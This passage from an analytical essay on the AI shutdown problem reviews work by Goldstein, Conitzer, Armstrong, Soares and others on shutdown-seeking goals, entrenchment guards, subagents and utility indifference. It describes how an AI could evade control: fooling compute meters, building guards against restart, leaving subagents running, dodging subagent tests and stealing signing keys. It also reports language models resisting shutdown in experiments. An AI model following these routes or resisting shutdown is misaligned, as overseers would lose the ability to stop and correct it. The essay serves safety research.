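Operators could send a stop command farther than they could confirm that it worked. Anything sent out could travel at most about 8.2 billion light-years, half the radius of the reachable universe, and still return or send a reply. Only around 2 billion galaxies are within that distance. Operators could send a stop command today to the other 18 billion or so reachable galaxies, but they would never find out whether it worked.

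These limits depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. Ord notes that the evidence doesn't yet rule out other models. In some of them, light could reach any galaxy given enough time, so a stop signal would eventually catch every probe slower than light. Ord also points out that signals reaching the edge of the region might be too faint and too stretched to detect, so a start message might be no more useful there than a stop message.

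The argument from reach therefore has some basis in physics, but it is about distance rather than power. Taking over a distant galaxy requires something that can survive the journey, slow down and build when it arrives, but a radio message may be enough to stop it.

### Stopping before anything leaves

If the operators stop the AI before the probe launches, they have nothing to pursue, and even a day before launch somebody can still unplug the probe. If they send a stop signal one day after launch to a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light, the signal has to travel 99 light-days, or about 2.6 trillion kilometres, to catch it. The premise of the local-goal proposal is correct, since local action is easier to stop than large-scale action, but this advantage depends on when the operators act.

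Shutting down a working factory cannot stop everything before it leaves, because some things have already left. On any normal day, the hypothetical plant has 12 trucks on the road and 300 orders with suppliers. A factory that sent nothing out would be easy to stop, but it would be useless to its owner.

The delay also includes the time it takes to notice a problem. A slow escape can matter as much as a fast probe if what escapes can multiply. If an escaped machine and all its copies each make one copy a day, there are 2 machines after one day and more than a billion after 30. A month's delay could then be a disaster even if none of them travels near the speed of light.

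The operators also don't fully control the timing. An AI that models the outside world and expects someone to interrupt it may have a reason to move its equipment out of the building early, just as the coffee-fetching AI had a reason to disable its button first. If the goal rewards only what happens in the building, a generator in another country is useful to the AI because the operators can't reach it quickly.

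The operators can still gain some time by delaying some of what leaves the building. For example, they could hold every purchase order for an hour before the system sends it, and keep the AI from changing the delay. During that hour, they can stop an order by deleting it. Afterwards they need the supplier's agreement, and the supplier may already have cut the steel. A longer delay would let the operators catch more mistakes, but it would also slow down the factory, and it wouldn't stop gas from escaping through the roof in the meantime.

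## An AI whose only goal is to be off

If the factory AI's only goal is to switch off, it no longer has a reason to move equipment beyond its operators' reach. Goldstein's proposal for AIs with this goal, written with the philosopher Pamela Robinson, is probably the best case for thinking that shutdown is easy to specify.

People trying to give an AI a safe goal usually look for one that matches what humans want. Such a goal is hard to describe and reach. Goldstein instead picks a goal that is easy to describe and reach but of no use to anyone else. He relies on obstacles to shutdown to make the AI useful.

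### Defining "off" with a meter

Under the proposal, an AI could count as off when its use of computing power falls below a threshold:

*C* < *θ*

where *C* is the computing power the AI is using and *θ* is a level the designers choose. Goldstein sees many reasons for AIs to monitor their own computing resources anyway, since this would help them plan their work, so *C* should be easy to obtain.

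This definition is attractive because an engineer could check it without understanding the AI's plans. It would also fill a gap in the formula Soares and colleagues published in 2015, which gave a high score to shutting down but did not specify which actions count as shutting down.

But the meter has to cover every computer the AI uses. If the AI rents a server that isn't connected to the meter, *C* can fall to zero while the AI keeps working. Even an accurate reading of zero shows only that the AI has halted. In the invented glass plant, the robots, the furnace thermostat and the trucks run their own programs on their own hardware, so none of them adds to *C*.

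The online discussion of an earlier draft of Goldstein's paper included another definition, for agents that run on language models. Some of these agents keep a "memory stream", a running record of their experiences, and under this definition such an agent would count as off once it stopped adding to the record. A critic replied that the agent could still act on the memories it already had, or keep its notes in a different file. Both definitions rely on a quantity that normally goes with being on, and a capable AI may find a way to meet either one while still on.

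### Rewarding shutdown in training

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by giving it a numerical reward for some behaviour and adjusting it to get more reward. Goldstein suggests putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving the AI a large reward every time it presses the button. The same reward would suit an AI that manages a business or one that writes code, whereas a safe goal for making paperclips would not help with either job.

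AIs often learn something slightly different from what their designers intended. In one of Goldstein's examples, programmers wanted an AI to pick up a simulated ball, but it learned to hover its hand in front of the ball so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A shutdown-seeking AI might similarly come to value pressing the button rather than being shut down. It would then have a reason to cut the wire behind the button so that it could keep pressing. The critic of the draft added that an AI trained on many tasks could learn that pressing the button is rewarded in the one training world that contains it, and never look for a button anywhere else.

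One possible remedy is to build the goal into the scale of the rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves the relevant theorems for agents related to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no real computer could run. It defines death as receiving no more percepts, which are the observations and rewards an agent needs to choose its next action. An agent that maximises its total reward treats death exactly like a permanent state that gives zero reward.

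Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on whether its total reward for staying alive is above or below zero. Suppose it can stop now or continue for ten steps at a reward of 0.3 each. Continuing gives a total of 3 and stopping gives 0, so it continues. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, continuing gives −7, so the agent stops. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't normally change what such an agent does, but it does here because the reward for death stays at zero. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment will avoid immediate, certain death if its rewards are never negative, and will seek it if they are always negative.

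With this method, nobody has to describe shutdown. But death in this model is permanent by definition. If somebody could restart the agent, it would receive negative rewards again, so it would have a reason to prevent the restart. The rewards also stop when the percepts do, so the agent is indifferent to what happens to people afterwards.

### Getting stuck on the way to the switch

Designers may be tempted to reward an AI for getting closer to shutdown as well as for shutting down. An AI that earns nothing until it opens a locked safe may never learn to open it, and partial rewards can speed up the learning. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can turn out. Their example has three states:

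- A *common state*, with a reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it has only a small chance of succeeding at each step.
- An *instrumental goal*, which the agent has to pass through, with a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- A *terminal goal*, with a large reward. It leads straight back to the common state.

Suppose the large reward is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100. An agent that keeps heading for the terminal goal spends, on average, 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

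If the designers mistakenly give the instrumental goal a reward of 5, the agent will wait there forever. Waiting earns 5 on every step, while heading for the terminal goal earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. Under the true rewards, the waiting agent gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

The same thing could happen if the goal is shutdown. An AI rewarded for each step towards the off switch may have a reason to stay on and keep collecting rewards. Marklund and colleagues present this as an argument, not an experimental result, and their main theorem covers only the three-state example. They cite related evidence from an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. Its learned reward function rewarded states from which success seemed likely, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

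Goldstein's button avoids this trap if only the final press earns a reward. Making every reward negative, including any bonus for progress, would also avoid it, because staying on could then never earn more than the zero reward for stopping.

### Obstacles between the AI and the switch

An AI that halted as soon as its owner started it would be safe but useless, so Goldstein proposes placing the AI in an "unfriendly environment". Designers worried about hacking, for example, could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open it once the AI has done its work. An AI that can't hack has to do the work. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, alerting the designers to its new ability. Designers worried about internet access could put the shutdown procedure on a website instead.

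*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea with two sandboxes, one inside the other. A sandbox is a computing environment that restricts what a program can reach. The AI works in the inner sandbox, and the off button is between the inner and outer ones. The AI's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to be helpful for as long as it can't. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the designers is enough to get out. For instance, the AI could open the inner sandbox by visiting a particular web page, or by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, since an AI good at those puzzles might also be good at manipulating people.

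Conitzer wants the AI to shut down "gracefully and quickly", without changing much else in the world. He also considers whether its goal should be to press the button or to be off. An AI that cares only about pressing the button might find a way to press it without switching off, and then gather resources to press it many more times to make sure it has been pressed. An AI that cares only about being off might blow up the world. Conitzer suggests combining the two goals, so that the AI aims to shut down by pressing the button.

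He then sets out conditions under which the design would provably work. Each AI has a list of scores for its various abilities, and some lists are dangerous. For every dangerous list there must be a lower one such that:

- an AI with at least the lower scores can get out of the inner sandbox;
- developers test an AI with scores between the two lists before they try a more powerful one;
- this AI immediately gets out and presses the button; and
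- the developers then stop creating stronger AIs.

If all of this holds, nobody creates a dangerous AI, because a weaker one sets off the alarm first. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous when it scores 8 out of 10 for hacking, and a score of 5 is enough to leave the inner sandbox. Developers who go from 4 to 6 get a warning at 6, but if they jump from 4 to 9, the first AI that can leave the inner sandbox is already dangerous.

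Conitzer acknowledges that these assumptions are strong. The most important one for specifying shutdown is that the AI presses the button immediately, and so does nothing dangerous between getting out and switching off. Conitzer worries that an AI that learned in training to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown until it had finished its secondary objective, possibly making major changes to the world in the process.

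There is some evidence that instructions to stop can compete with a task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

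Thorstad is cautious about these results, because the experiment used a single task in which the models couldn't do significant harm. He also reports that researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. None of the models had shutdown as its main goal, so the experiment doesn't test Conitzer's design. But it suggests that designers couldn't rely on telling an AI to treat shutdown as its first priority, and would have to check whether it did.

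The obstacles also create problems. The AI might waste time trying to escape, although Conitzer thinks designers could make it worthwhile for the AI to give up quickly and get on with its job. More awkwardly, the AI might run essential services for years and then work out how to switch itself off, when people can no longer manage without it. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves. Goldstein suggests using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development and later deploying AIs with other goals. This makes the deployed AIs more useful but removes the alarm.

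If people control the switch, the AI may try to make them use it, as the coffee-fetching AI would if shutdown scored too highly. Readers of Goldstein's draft pointed out that the most effective method might be to do something appalling, such as killing thousands of people. The published paper argues that designers can make misbehaving a worse way for the AI to get shut down than doing its work. For example, they could respond to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which leaves the AI almost off, with too little computing power to manipulate anyone or speed up the process. This might work well against an AI that produces disturbing pictures to annoy its users. It is much less reassuring if the AI can do serious damage before anyone responds, and the slow shutdown would deter the AI only if the AI expected it.

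### What a shutdown utility function has to do

Obstacles can keep a weak AI working, but a strong AI can get past them, so its safety depends on the goal itself. Arbital defines a *shutdown utility function* as one whose best attainable outcome is that the AI harmlessly switches itself off. The function must produce this behaviour in a generally intelligent agent, one that would make paperclips if given that goal instead, because otherwise an inert object such as a rock would qualify.

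The function must also be *omni-safe*, meaning the AI shuts down safely even if every other outcome is available to it as a primitive action. A primitive action is something an agent can do directly, as a person can raise a finger. For example, an AI might have a control panel with a button for every possible outcome, including one for seizing every power station on Earth. If all the buttons were equally easy to press and nobody could interfere, an AI with an omni-safe goal would still choose to switch itself off quietly.

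A shutdown goal looks safe mainly because switching off is easier than taking over, and this test removes that difference. Goldstein's proposal depends on the difference. It assumes that an AI with access to its own off button will press it, partly because any more ambitious plan would be riskier.

An AI won't reliably meet the standard if it gives every outcome the same utility, even though it then has no reason to do anything. Suppose every outcome scores 5. Switching off, carrying on and setting fire to the glass plant all have an expected utility of 5, so the rule "choose the action with the highest expected utility" doesn't single out any of them. What the AI does depends on details of its program, such as which action comes first on its list.

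Arbital's concern is that the AI's internal systems would keep running by inertia, and that the result might be coherent and harmful. In the glass plant, one routine might keep ordering gas while another kept looking for ways to get more of it. To avoid this, a shutdown utility function has to rank harmless behaviour above everything else, which requires a way to identify harmless behaviour.

A reader of the Arbital article suggested giving the AI the objective of making the chance that it runs its power-off routine greater than 99.999%. If an ordinary halt already meets this threshold, the AI gains nothing from more certainty, so it has no reason to build a guard. It also has no reason to avoid building one, because a plan with a guard meets the objective too. The reader also noticed that the AI might copy itself to get around the routine.

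### When a guard is worth building

The earlier example of entrenchment, in which an AI builds a guard to stop people from restarting it, assumed that building the guard had no downside and that the guard was certain to work. In practice, the operators might notice the AI building it.

Suppose the scores are the same as before, 1 for staying off forever and 0 otherwise, but the chance of a restart after an ordinary halt is now 1%. Halting at once then gives an expected utility of 0.99. Building a guard first gives 0.9999 if the guard works and 0.95 if the operators catch the AI. If *p* is the chance that the guard works, building it is better when:

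0.9999*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*) > 0.99

This is true when *p* is greater than 0.04 ÷ 0.0499, or about 0.80. An AI that gives itself a 70% chance of success will halt at once, because building the guard has an expected utility of only about 0.985. At 90%, the guard's expected utility is about 0.995, so the AI builds it. As with a goal limited to one building, the goal becomes more dangerous as the AI becomes more capable.

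The result depends on what happens if the operators catch the AI and on how likely they are to restart it after an ordinary halt. The table gives some invented cases.

| Goal and circumstances | Halt at once | Guard works | Operators catch the AI | Guard pays if its chance of success is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off forever; getting caught makes a restart more likely | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.95 | Above about 80% |
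| Off forever; operators who catch the AI let it shut down | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | Anything above zero |
| Off forever; developers often restart it | 0.4 | 0.9999 | 0.1 | Above about 33% |
| Off at noon tomorrow | 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.95 | Never high enough |

Goldstein has several arguments against this kind of entrenchment. One is that an AI that has shut down can't do anything more, whereas an AI that has made a thousand paperclips can still make more, or count them again in case it was wrong. An AI whose goal is to be off also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because if it is thinking at all, it must still be on.

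These arguments remove the need for endless checking, but not the reason for a guard. The AI is unsure what other people will do next year, and it can't settle that by noticing whether it is thinking now. It can, however, build a guard that keeps working after it switches off.

Goldstein also argues that trying to disempower humanity first would be risky, because people might respond by preventing the shutdown, and that a reasonable attempt to switch off straight away would be more reliable. This is a fair point if failure is bad for the AI, as it is in the first row of the table. But it may not be, because operators who discover the AI building a guard will probably switch it off, which is its goal.

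For an AI that wants to stay off, getting caught is bad only if it makes a later restart more likely. For example, investigators might restart the AI to find out what it had been planning. But if the operators would be so alarmed that they would delete it, getting caught could be better for the AI than halting quietly. The AI would then have a reason to start building the guard no matter how likely the attempt was to fail.

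Goldstein adds that people who notice such an attempt can always let the AI shut down rather than resist it. This could end a dangerous confrontation, but it also weakens the deterrent. In the second row of the table, an AI that gets caught is no worse off than one that halted at once, so it might as well try. The operators could restore the deterrent by threatening to restart any AI that misbehaves, but carrying out the threat would mean turning a dangerous machine back on.

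A footnote in Goldstein's draft suggests a different punishment. The AI would aim for a "happy shutdown" and try to avoid a "sad shutdown", so operators could threaten a manipulative AI with the sad one without having to leave it running. But the AI would then have a reason to disable the button that triggers the sad shutdown, much as the coffee-fetching AI had a reason to disable its only button.

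The third row shows a conflict within the proposal. Goldstein considers it an advantage that developers can respond to an early shutdown by adjusting the environment and trying again. Conitzer worries that they will do this too readily, strengthening the inner sandbox each time. If the AI expects them to restart it, and regards the restarted system as itself, an ordinary halt no longer gives it much chance of staying off, so building a guard becomes worthwhile even with much lower odds of success.

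Making the shutdown temporary doesn't necessarily help. Goldstein suggests that an AI seeking temporary shutdown might set up cyber defences to stop people from permanently disabling it while it is off, particularly if it has a secondary goal to return to. An AI seeking permanent shutdown could use similar defences to stop people from turning it back on.

### Goals that don't depend on staying off

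An AI has less reason to build the guard if its goal covers only a short time after it switches off. Consider an AI whose only goal is to be off at noon tomorrow. Its operators are very unlikely to restart it before then, so halting at once gives an expected utility of 0.999999. Building a guard gives at most 0.9999, because even if nobody interferes, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the work goes wrong and leaves the AI running at noon. Halting at once is therefore always the better choice, however good the AI is at avoiding detection.

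The AI would gain nothing by building the guard even if the operators who caught it didn't punish it and let it shut down, with the same 0.999999 chance of being off at noon. A flawless guard, with a score of exactly 1, could still be worth building, but it would raise the AI's score by at most one in a million. If getting caught lowered the score to 0.95, the AI would need to be more than 99.998% sure of success for the guard to be worth building.

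Goldstein notes that goals with a deadline may be particularly resistant to entrenchment, although an AI that is unsure of the time may still entrench. The noon goal also leaves the AI free to do anything before noon that doesn't interfere with being off on time, so a designer would need to add something like Conitzer's "quickly".

The noon goal also expires. If someone restarts the AI at 3 p.m., nothing it does can change whether it was off at noon. Every outcome then has the same utility, so the AI is back in the undefined state that Arbital warns about. The designers would have to set a new deadline every time they started it.

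The goal also isn't omni-safe, because it wouldn't guarantee safety if the AI could bring about any outcome at the press of a button. The AI could choose any outcome in which it was certain to be off at noon. All of these score 1, including harmless ones and ones in which a guard has taken over the Earth. The noon goal gives the AI reason to avoid a takeover in realistic circumstances, but it doesn't rank a takeover below a harmless stop.

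A hypothetical AI called Sleepy-Bot has an even simpler goal, which is to deactivate itself on the computer it is running on. It achieves this goal as soon as its computation ends, even if it is later restarted, so it would gain nothing by guarding against restarts. Even if Sleepy-Bot were superintelligent, it might just switch itself off, since no other way of reaching its goal would be much better.

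Sleepy-Bot is a good answer to the argument that an AI whose goal is to be off would take over the universe. Sleepy-Bot also doesn't need to understand or share its operators' intentions, so this part of the shutdown problem may not require intent alignment.

But a small error in the goal can bring the danger back. If training produces an AI that tries to shut down as many times as possible, it has a reason to take control of both the off switch and the on switch and use them forever. Goldstein mentions this possible error and thinks such an AI would be particularly likely to entrench. If the AI wants every copy of itself to be off, it might build another AI to hunt them down, so it matters what counts as "itself". A commenter on the draft raised the opposite problem, that an AI that cares about shutting down only once might turn itself back on and then do whatever it liked.

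Even a perfect Sleepy-Bot would only halt. If one were running the glass plant and reached its off switch, it would stop at once, with 12 trucks on the road and a batch of chemicals in the reactor. It would have no reason to arrange for someone to take over the plant first. Its goal also doesn't cover any successors it has built.

The designers could tell the AI to make the plant safe before switching off. But then its utility would depend on the plant as well as on its own computation, and it would have a reason to stay on until it was confident that the reactor was cool. If the goal required the reactor to stay cool after the AI switched off, a guard could become worthwhile again, this time to protect the cooling pump.

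## Machines and programs left running

Sleepy-Bot would have no reason to stop a program it had written, even if that program went on running the glass plant for years. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper with Soares, thinks the real difficulty in turning an AI off is what it leaves running. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), he says that turning off the original AI achieves little once it has created subagents to carry out its task. He calls installing an off button trivial and says that designers can motivate an AI to let people press it.

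### Why an AI would leave something running

Armstrong begins by arguing that an AI can almost always further its goal, whatever it is, by creating something else with the same goal. A second program can work while the first is busy and carry on if the first breaks down.

An AI can also get around limits by delegating. Suppose the glass plant's designers let its AI use 1,000 hours of processor time a month to plan deliveries. The AI could spend 10 of those hours writing a planning program with no limit and put it on a rented server. The program could then use a million hours while the AI stayed within its own limit. The same method gets around a limit on energy, provided the AI can build the subagent within its allowance. An AI confined to one computer can stay there while planning an unconfined copy of itself. An AI that only has to do well enough can meet that standard by building another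 that never stops trying to do better.

An AI with the goal of switching itself off can use the same trick, because the goal covers only that AI. It meets the goal even if its subagents are still working, so the goal gives it no reason to switch them off as well.

This last step shows that the AI has no reason to stop its subagents, not that it has a reason to create them. If Sleepy-Bot is next to its off switch, it doesn't need help to press it. The problem arises when an AI has already done some work, as any useful AI will have.

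One reader objected that subagents less capable than the AI would be much less dangerous without it. This is probably true of the glass plant's 40 robots, which soon run out of panes to move. The reply was that an AI under restrictions would gain most from a subagent that was as capable as itself and was not under them.

### What counts as a subagent?

Designers could try telling the AI to switch off its subagents before itself, but then they would have to define a subagent. Armstrong considers this almost impossible. His doubtful cases include:

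- *A corporation*, which could go on pursuing the AI's goal after everyone who dealt with the AI has left.
- *A thousand pieces of code* on different computers that occasionally communicate, none of which may be pursuing anything by itself.
- *An employee*, who may have other reasons for doing the work.
- *An idea* that spreads through the population and might make everyone who believes it a subagent.

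The best definition he has found is that subagents are reactive intelligences with planning abilities. If a subagent is present, a meteor heading for Earth might never arrive, because it would see the meteor coming and divert it. A test for subagents could therefore look for large natural events that have unexpectedly little effect.

An AI could evade this test by programming its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition describes. For example, if inspectors at the glass plant look for hidden programs by cutting off the gas for an hour and watching for a response, the AI can write a program that ignores any interruption shorter than a day.

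In Armstrong's second objection, an alien on an asteroid will reorganise the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. Suppose the test for a subagent is whether meteors are diverted. If Earth has no subagent, the alien diverts the meteors as it reorganises the solar system, so the test wrongly indicates a subagent. If Earth has a subagent that ignores meteors, the alien does nothing, the meteors arrive, and the test wrongly indicates that there is no subagent.

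The plant's night shift could replace the alien in this example. If the workers cool the reactor by hand whenever they find no controller doing it, a test based on steady temperature will detect a controller that doesn't exist. Avoiding this mistake would require excluding the effects of other agents, but that requires a definition of an agent, which the test was meant to provide.

In a 2016 post, *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong tries to measure how much information a subagent processes. An AI called Clippy wants a paperclip behind one of 100 doors, and opening one door seals the others forever. Somebody will announce the right door a few seconds after Clippy goes to sleep. A robot that picks a door at random has a 1% chance of getting the paperclip, while one that listens to the announcement is certain to get it. The difference shows that the second robot is processing information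 on Clippy's behalf.

Armstrong then adds a guard. An unarmed robot has to negotiate with the guard or trick them, which takes a lot of information processing, but a robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking. The deadliest robot therefore scores lowest, so a low score would be a poor reason to leave a machine running. Armstrong expected the approach to fail unless something was added to it.

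His earlier post *Detecting agents and subagents* looks for importance instead. If you could tell a resource-gathering AI only a few facts about the world, you would almost certainly mention a powerful rival if one existed. A sudden shift of importance from one place to another could be a sign that the rival has created a subagent. A reader pointed out that this is really a definition of powerful things. Detecting those may be more useful for a shutdown, but it would miss something dangerous that isn't powerful, such as a truck parked across a level crossing.

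Armstrong can't define subagents well enough to ban them, so he considers limiting the AI's total influence, including any influence through subagents. Impact measures are meant to do this, but they also have a loophole involving subagents. He thinks the most promising version is an AI that tries to make itself undetectable in the future, because its subagents would be traces it had to erase. But it would also have a reason to erase its log files, which a shutdown should preserve, according to Arbital.

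### Leftovers that don't plan

Armstrong's test can also sort more ordinary leftovers. The table applies it to four things that the glass plant's AI might leave behind.

| Left behind | Reacts to events? | Plans? | What it could do after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace thermostat | Yes | No | Burn gas for a year |
| Scheduled job that restarts the AI at midnight | No | No | Undo the halt |
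| Contract for weekly sand deliveries | No, but the supplier does | No, but the supplier does | Fill the yard with sand |
| Successor model that the AI has trained | Yes | Probably | Anything the AI could have done |

The supplier's staff would pass the test, but of the rest, only the successor is likely to. The scheduled job clearly fails, because it is a line in a file that starts a program at a set time and has no intelligence. Yet it is one of the first things the operators need to find.

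*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If someone replaces the heater a thermostat controls with a cooler, the thermostat keeps responding as before, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it count as an agent when taken together.

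In the glass plant, the AI is part of that process, because it chose the furnace temperature and could change it. Halting the AI leaves a thermostat that nobody is adjusting. The thermostat alone is less of an agent than the thermostat and AI together, but it is more likely to hold the wrong temperature when conditions change.

Kenton and colleagues say that a model trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent either, because its behaviour is fixed once training ends. A successor would presumably be an agent if it could read a notice that a valve now worked in reverse and act on it. But one that kept turning the valve the wrong way wouldn't be safer to leave running.

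Neither test is a good guide to what the operators should stop. The broader definition that made the reactor's cooling controller a subagent also covers the thermostat, but arguably not the scheduled job. The operators would do better with a list of everything the AI had started, including things that don't count as agents. They would still need a way to keep the AI from leaving things off the list.

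### Passing the stop command on

Soares and colleagues define a corrigible AI as one that, among other things, builds subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. People can correct today's systems by stopping and changing them, but a system that has created subsystems or rewritten itself may be very hard to correct without its cooperation. If the subsystems don't obey the shutdown button, the button stops a smaller share of the operation each time the AI builds another one.

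Later work treats this requirement in different ways. Thorstad excludes it from his version of the shutdown problem. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an AI's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which may fail because the AI has already created subagents that won't stop.

Utility indifference, the correction term described earlier, doesn't meet the requirement, and its formula shows why. It combines the shutdown utility function *U*<sub>S</sub> with another, *U*<sub>N</sub>, for normal work. If *a* is the action the AI takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, its overall utility is:

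*U* = *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button

*U* = *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*) if somebody does

Let *v*<sub>N</sub>(*a*) be the normal utility the AI expects after action *a* if nobody presses the button, and *v*<sub>S</sub>(*a*) the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. The correction is:

*f*(*a*) = *v*<sub>N</sub>(*a*) − *v*<sub>S</sub>(*a*)

The AI therefore expects a total of *v*<sub>S</sub>(*a*) + *v*<sub>N</sub>(*a*) − *v*<sub>S</sub>(*a*) = *v*<sub>N</sub>(*a*) if somebody presses the button, and the same if nobody does. After a press, the second action can't change the correction, so the AI takes the action that scores highest on *U*<sub>S</sub>, which is to shut down.

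The trouble is that *v*<sub>S</sub> has cancelled out of the first choice. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that is starting a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines come to a safe halt when someone presses the button, but this takes slightly more work. With some invented numbers, its choice looks like this:

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
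|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses it | 99.9 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility if somebody does | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction | 99.9 | 1,000,100 |
| Total if somebody presses it | 99.9 | 100 |

The AI writes software that ignores the button. It can predict that the machines will keep running after a shutdown, which *U*<sub>S</sub> scores very low, but the correction fully offsets that low score. Soares and colleagues prove that the AI will make this choice however little it saves by doing so and however large the penalty.

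It is hard to make an AI preserve its stop function while also pursuing its normal goal as usual until someone presses the button. The two requirements conflict because an AI that cared only about its normal goal wouldn't put any resources into a stop function. An AI told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else could entrench itself in another way, by using up valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

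Soares and colleagues object to adding a separate penalty for building machines without off buttons, because the AI would still have a reason to look for machines that the penalty's wording didn't cover. They compare such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Armstrong's own version of utility indifference avoids the failure with the machinery, but it leads the AI to act as if it had false beliefs and to take bad gambles.

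### A second production line

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tests a fix in a simulated car factory. The factory's AI makes petrol cars until someone presses a button, after which it should make only electric ones. Before then, the AI can build a second petrol line controlled by a subagent. The subagent can be a type that stops when the AI signals it or a type that never stops, and both cost the same to build.

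An AI with a correction term like the one above was indifferent between building the line that could stop and the one that could not. It built the line that could stop once it was given a penalty of 10,000, which applied whenever an AI pursuing only the shutdown goal would be unable to reach a minimum score. Another version multiplied the correction by 0.9, so that some of the loss from a bad shutdown affected the AI's earlier decisions. That AI also chose the line that could stop, but it gained a weak incentive to lobby people about when to press the button.

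The repair works only for harms that the shutdown goal measures. In the simulation, this goal counts finished cars, so a subagent that makes only petrol engines could continue forever without penalty. The paper considers penalising every subagent that can't stop, but this brings back the problem of defining "subagent" and "stop".

Even a good definition may not settle what the AI should do about people. The paper describes a hobby club, started and funded by the AI, whose members enjoy building engines for its cars. After the button press, the AI will probably end the funding, but it is unclear whether it may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from starting another with their own money. The paper suggests using property rights as a boundary, so that "stop" means reducing motion and some kinds of energy use in whatever the AI owns. Under this definition, the AI would leave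 the second club alone, but in the glass plant it would switch off the reactor's cooling pump.

The paper ultimately relies on a more general incentive. An AI that is unsure what it will need to do next month has a good reason to build subagents it can stop and reassign, even if the controls require extra resources. This incentive is plausible for an AI that expects to keep working, but it leaves the controls with the AI. In the simulation, the second line stops only if the main AI sends it a signal, so cutting the AI's power first would leave the line running.

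Another design in the same paper could help with that. The AI's off button is a process that checks for regular, cryptographically signed messages from a control centre run by people, and counts the button as pressed if the messages stop. If every subagent made the same check, people could stop them all by ending the messages, even if the main AI was already off. The cooling pump would need an exception, and a capable AI might steal the signing key and send the messages itself. The main AI would also need a reason to build the check into its subagents. The paper suggests that society could make parts with built-in stop functions cheaper than parts without them. That might be enough for an AI that buys its machines, but not for one that makes everything itself.

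### Would an AI's helpers seek shutdown too?

An AI that has to finish a job before it can reach its off switch may build subagents to help. Goldstein and Robinson accept that these subagents could be dangerous if they don't seek shutdown, but they expect the AI to recognise the danger. People have a reason to build shutdown-seeking AIs because AIs with other goals may behave in unpredictable and harmful ways. An AI designing a subagent faces a similar risk, since the subagent might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one badly. Shutdown is a safe goal for any task, so the AI might give its subagents the same goal.

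In the discussion of Goldstein's draft, a critic called Gwern replied that the goal of switching itself off doesn't make an AI want other AIs to switch off too. Another commenter gave an example in which an AI earns access to its off switch by writing an AI research assistant. The first AI may find it easiest to keep the assistant safe by locking it up rather than giving it a good goal. People check the work, find it useful and let the first AI shut down, after which the assistant starts trying to escape.

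Goldstein's argument works only if the AI loses something when its helper misbehaves. This is reasonable while the AI is still on, because a rebellious helper could ruin the work or alarm the operators into keeping the switch locked. The critics assume that the AI's goal doesn't cover what a separate system does after the AI is off. Suppose a shutdown-seeking helper has a 98% chance of finishing the job, while a locked-up helper has a 99% chance but will escape a week after the AI shuts down. If the AI cares only about reaching its switch, it builds the locked-up helper.

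The shutdown-seeking helper could well be the less reliable one, because it would keep working only if its own off switch were locked. Somebody would also have to unlock the switch at the right time, and the AI that built the helper might already be off by then.

An AI with the goal of staying off forever would have some reason to care about later events, since a helper might restart it. But it would then want a helper that prevented restarts, which is the guard from the entrenchment argument. The only reason Sleepy-Bot has no use for a guard is that it is indifferent to everything that happens after it shuts down, including what its helpers do.

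The critics' premise would fail if the AI regarded its successor as part of itself, because shutting itself down would then require stopping the successor too. Goldstein replied to Gwern that an AI with human-level intelligence would probably have some idea of what counted as itself, and that designers could use that idea to define shutdown. Gwern doubted that there was a correct answer to what counted as the same AI once someone had retrained a model or combined it with another.

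Gwern also pointed out that selection favours successors that don't shut down. If an AI creates 1,000 successors and 990 of them seek shutdown, they switch themselves off when they can. The other 10 keep running and may create successors of their own. Goldstein's argument would therefore have to hold for almost every helper, and for the helpers' own helpers. The comparison with people isn't entirely reassuring either, since people know about these risks and mostly build AIs with other goals.

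The critics' argument seems stronger to me, because their premise is true of the goal that makes Sleepy-Bot safe. Operators could make Goldstein's premise true for a while by keeping the off switch locked until they had inspected everything the AI had built. The AI would then have a reason to build helpers that passed the inspection, but not necessarily helpers that would stop a week later.

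## Aborting a plan and undoing its effects

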